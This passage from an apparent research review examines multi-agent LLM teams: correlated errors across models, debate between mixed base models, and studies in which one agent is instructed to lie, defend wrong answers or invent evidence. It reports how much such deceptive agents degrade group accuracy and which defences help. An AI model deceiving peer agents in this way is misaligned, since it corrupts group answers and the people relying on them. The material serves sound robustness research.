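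The comparison also leaves out answers of "unknown", where Grok stood out. The lie reduced the share of Grok's groups with a majority for the true location by 79.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 47.9 points for the other two models. The paper did not test this difference, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance with 120 stories. Grok's groups found the true location most often when every agent was honest and least often when one agent lied. Some of that drop may be justified caution, since the lie made the evidence inconclusive.

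Adding agents had a similar effect to using a more cautious model. When three observers with no first-hand evidence joined the discussion, there were 90% fewer majorities for the planted location, but there were also fewer for the true location, and more groups ended undecided. This is an improvement if a person can investigate the undecided cases, or if acting on a false answer would do more harm than not acting. It is less useful when the system must always choose an answer.

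## Groups that mix base models

Nearly every team described so far ran on a single base model, so its agents shared blind spots. Giving each agent a different model could help, because models from different developers should make different mistakes, which would let one agent catch or outvote another's error. Mixing could also fail to help, or even do harm, if different models make many of the same mistakes or a weak agent misleads the strong ones.

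### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Pairs from the same developer chose the same wrong option more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. Upgrading a mixed team to more accurate models may therefore make its members' errors more alike.

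Faulty questions can inflate such figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found only seven questions, out of more than 12,000, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Newer models still share errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. It scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance and one is the maximum possible. It also measured how similarly the models write by compressing their texts together, because texts that share patterns compress to a smaller size. The average score was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that differed most. An engineer could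 use writing samples to choose models whose errors overlap less, but some overlap would remain.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose that each agent is right with probability 0.8. On a share c of questions, all the agents are right together or wrong together, and on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two agents' correctness is then c, and a majority vote is right with probability

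0.8c + (1 − c)V

where V is the accuracy of a fully independent vote, 0.896 for three agents and 0.980 for nine. The table uses three measured correlations. The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which had nine models judge the same items, and the other two are those that Li and Hai found between model families and within one model.

| Correlation | Agents | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
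|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent | 0.896 | 0.980 |
| 0.39 | Nine different judges | 0.859 | 0.910 |
| 0.6 | Different model families | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| 0.84 | One model asked repeatedly | 0.815 | 0.829 |

Mixing helps in this example, where three different models beat three copies of one model by 2 to 4 points. But at a correlation of 0.6, nine different models are less accurate than three independent agents. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that its nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more such judges could never raise this above 2.6. Li and Hai calculate that if each agent is right 80% of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of agents from different model families would cut the error rate from 20% to between 4% and 18%, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated.

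The example also assumes that all the models are equally good. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, a vote among them is right 86.8% of the time even when their errors are independent, so the best agent would do better alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

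### When mixed groups debate

Discussion could in principle recover a right answer that a vote would miss. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested this with groups of three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent answered a question on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) or school mathematics (GSM8K), then revised its answer twice after reading the others' reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote before and after the discussion, in percent.

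| Agents | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama alone | 57.0 | 55.6 | 76.4 |
| Mistral alone | 41.6 | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
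| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 mixed cases, and in many groups accuracy kept falling from one round to the next. The standard errors reach about 4 points, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance. Mixing was probably not the cause of the decline, because accuracy also fell in groups of three identical models, by an average of 2.5 points compared with 2.0 in the mixed groups. A clearer drawback of mixing is that in 20 of the 21 cases, the group's accuracy after debate was lower than its best member's accuracy alone.

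The GSM8K results also show how a group benefits when its weak members make different mistakes. Before debate, a group of one GPT agent and two Mistral agents was right on 90.2% of the questions. Mistral alone was right on 34.2%, so one or both of the Mistral agents could have been right on at most about 68%. On many of the other questions, GPT's answer must have won without support from either Mistral agent, presumably because they gave different wrong numbers and the three-way tie went to GPT.

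Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The paper shows the share of each kind of change only in charts. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it, and some agents that kept a right answer in the first round abandoned it in the second. Telling the agents they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases these changes became more common.

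Later studies give similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B judged whether answers were correct, and when they disagreed at first, the correct agent changed its judgment in 35–40% of cases. A debate between Qwen3-4B and two smaller Qwen models was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for Qwen3-4B alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared two mixed teams with teams that used only one of the same models. The mixed teams did worse than a team of the better model in six of eight comparisons. On a hard mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B together scored 33.7%, while a team of Qwen agents scored 58.8%. All these models are small, so the results may not hold for debates among the frontier models of 2026.

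### A stronger peer and a weaker one

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) started with three agents running on the same model, replaced one with an agent running on another model, and measured how much more the other two improved after one exchange. Across nine pairings on mathematics questions, the extra gain averaged 9.6 points when the replacement was more accurate than the original model, and 0.5 points when it was less accurate.

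The gain was roughly proportional to the newcomer's lead in accuracy times its "reception", the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switched to the right one when the newcomer started out right. Two Qwen-7B agents gained 7.9 points from a Gemma-3-12B peer with a 9-point lead, and 16.9 points from a GPT-OSS-120B peer with a 21.5-point lead. Reception was about 60% in both cases. Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges. If the newcomer is right on every question that the others get right, its lead equals the share of questions on which it can help them.

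Weaker peers still influenced agents' answers. In a test on multi-step questions, Gemma agents with a wrong answer switched to the right one 62.5% of the time when a weaker Qwen peer had it. But the Qwen peer also led them to abandon right answers, so the net gain was only 1.2 points. Scripted peers produced the same trade-off between harmful and beneficial revision.

In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could make the comparison, the group's best majority result never exceeded the stronger peer's best accuracy. Debate beat a single answer from the stronger peer in only three of nine pairings, although it used 41 to 87 times as many tokens. An engineer with unrestricted access to the stronger model would usually do better to ask it directly.

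Relying on one strong member is risky if that member is compromised. When the researchers told the newcomer to defend a wrong answer, the other agents abandoned right answers more often than in a single-model group, by 10.2 points if the newcomer was the stronger model and by 0.4 points if it was the weaker one. This fits the earlier finding that more capable models make more effective faulty agents. After four rounds of revision, the Qwen agents were 21.4 points above the single-model group with an honest GPT-OSS peer and 6.2 points below it with a deceptive one.

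### A different model as protection against a liar

Mixing base models may still help when one member of the group is already lying. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, by Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), two honest Llama-3.1-70B agents debated hard mathematics problems with a third Llama agent that defended a wrong answer. On questions that both honest agents had answered correctly at first, at least one of them ended up wrong 30.8% of the time. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced one of the honest Llama agents, this rate fell to 6.1%. When the experiment used GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the same replacement lowered the rate from 9.1% to 5.4%.

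These figures probably overstate the protection. GPT-OSS counts as one of the two honest agents in the mixed group, so part of the drop may come from GPT-OSS keeping its right answers. GPT-OSS is much more accurate than Llama on these problems (80% against 44%), so the improvement may come from its higher accuracy rather than from mixing base models. The study did not test a stronger model from the defenders' own family.

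The same paper calculates how likely a new member would have to be dishonest before adding it did more harm than good. It measures harm by the share of changed answers that end up wrong, which was 89% with three honest Llama agents, 35% with an honest GPT-OSS peer and 90% with a deceptive one. By this measure, adding GPT-OSS does more good than harm unless the chance that it is dishonest exceeds 98%. The threshold is much lower, about 59%, when calculated from final accuracy. The two Llama agents were right 42% of the time without GPT-OSS, 71% with an honest GPT-OSS peer and 22% with a deceptive one. The gain is therefore 29 points and the loss is 20, which gives a threshold of 29/(29 + 20).

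### Deception in a Mixture of Agents

Mixture-of-Agents is a layered design in which several models draft answers and later models combine them. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a version with seven agents. Three agents answer the user's question independently. Three more read all of those answers and write new ones, and a final agent, the aggregator, turns the second set into one response. The first two layers mostly used WizardLM-2-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, with Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator.

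On AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares a system's answers to 805 questions with those of an older GPT-4 model. Llama-3.1-70B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 38.1% alone and 49.2% with the six agents' help. When one of the six, in the second layer, was instructed to argue for the opposite conclusion and invent evidence, the win rate fell to 37.9%, slightly below the model's rate alone.

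That deceptive agent ran on Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in the group. Making the agent deceptive instead of honest lowered the score by 11.3 points when it ran on the 405B model, 4.5 points on Mixtral-8x22B and 7.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Wolf and colleagues conclude that larger deceivers are more dangerous. The 405B result supports this, but Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, did more damage than Mixtral.

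The study also varied the size of the aggregator, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. The first six agents read the passage, and the honest ones also knew the right answer. Deceptive agents argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. The aggregator did not see the passage and had to rely on the agents' arguments. The table shows how often the aggregator answered correctly.

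| Deceptive agents among the six | 8B aggregator | 70B aggregator | 405B aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 43.0% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 8.2% | 8.4% |

A larger aggregator resisted deception better, but most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, however, one deceptive agent did about the same damage regardless of the aggregator's size. The study gives only partial support for using the strongest model as the aggregator.

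What each agent could see mattered more. When the researchers gave each agent a different excerpt instead of the whole passage, a group with Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator was still right 92.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 44.3% when one agent in the second layer was deceptive and ignored the other agents' messages. Removing that agent and its excerpt raised accuracy by 45 points. The deception lowered accuracy far more than the missing information did, as with the false witness in the stories about moved objects.

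Deceivers were less effective when they read honest messages first. Three deceptive agents in the first layer lowered the 70B aggregator's accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer, who read the honest first-layer answers, lowered it only to 64.2%. When second-layer deceivers couldn't read those answers, they did more damage than first-layer deceivers.

One defence worked well on both tests. It sorted the second layer's three answers into two groups by meaning and discarded the smaller group before the aggregator read the rest. Accuracy with split passages rose from 44% to 82%, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.9% to 50.2%. But if two agents shared an error, this method would discard the only right answer.

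### Contributor, reviewer or final agent

In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) used a program called UniMASO to choose the base model for each role. UniMASO adjusts the agents' prompts and models together, using test runs to estimate how each change affects the agent's own output, the agents that read that output and the final answer. It could choose among three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek-V4 models, Flash and the more expensive Pro.

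In a team with a central agent, UniMASO's mix of base models averaged 70.4 out of 100 on five tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. The best team running entirely on DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 69.8, and UniMASO's team cost 85.2% less to run. Much of the saving came from not using the most expensive model throughout the team. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with an optimised prompt cost about the same as the mixed team and scored 68.3, about 2 points lower.

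UniMASO assigned the larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to 78.8% of the roles that involved reasoning or checking work, compared with 47.8% of the roles that involved processing or summarising information. This suggests that a strong model is more useful as a contributor or reviewer than as a summariser. The paper puts reasoning and verification in one group, so the result doesn't show whether a strong model is more useful as a contributor or as a reviewer.

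A final agent that has to judge the others' work may need a strong model too. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) had GLM-4.7-Flash make several attempts at each task, then gave them to an aggregator. Using the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 as the aggregator generally improved results. On one web-research test, MiniMax-M2.5 answered more questions correctly than GLM-4.7-Flash had solved in at least one of its eight attempts, so it must have done more than pick the best attempt. The two papers are compatible if the important distinction is between condensing other agents' work and evaluating it.

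Neither result shows where a strong model gives the most protection against misleading context, because nobody planted false information in these tests. A search for low cost and high accuracy on clean tasks could make a group more vulnerable. It might assign summarising to a small model because that model does it well enough when every source is reliable, although the summarising agent may be the only one to see that two sources conflict. An engineer using such a search for a system that reads web pages could include false pages in the test runs, so that the search also compares how well models handle false information.
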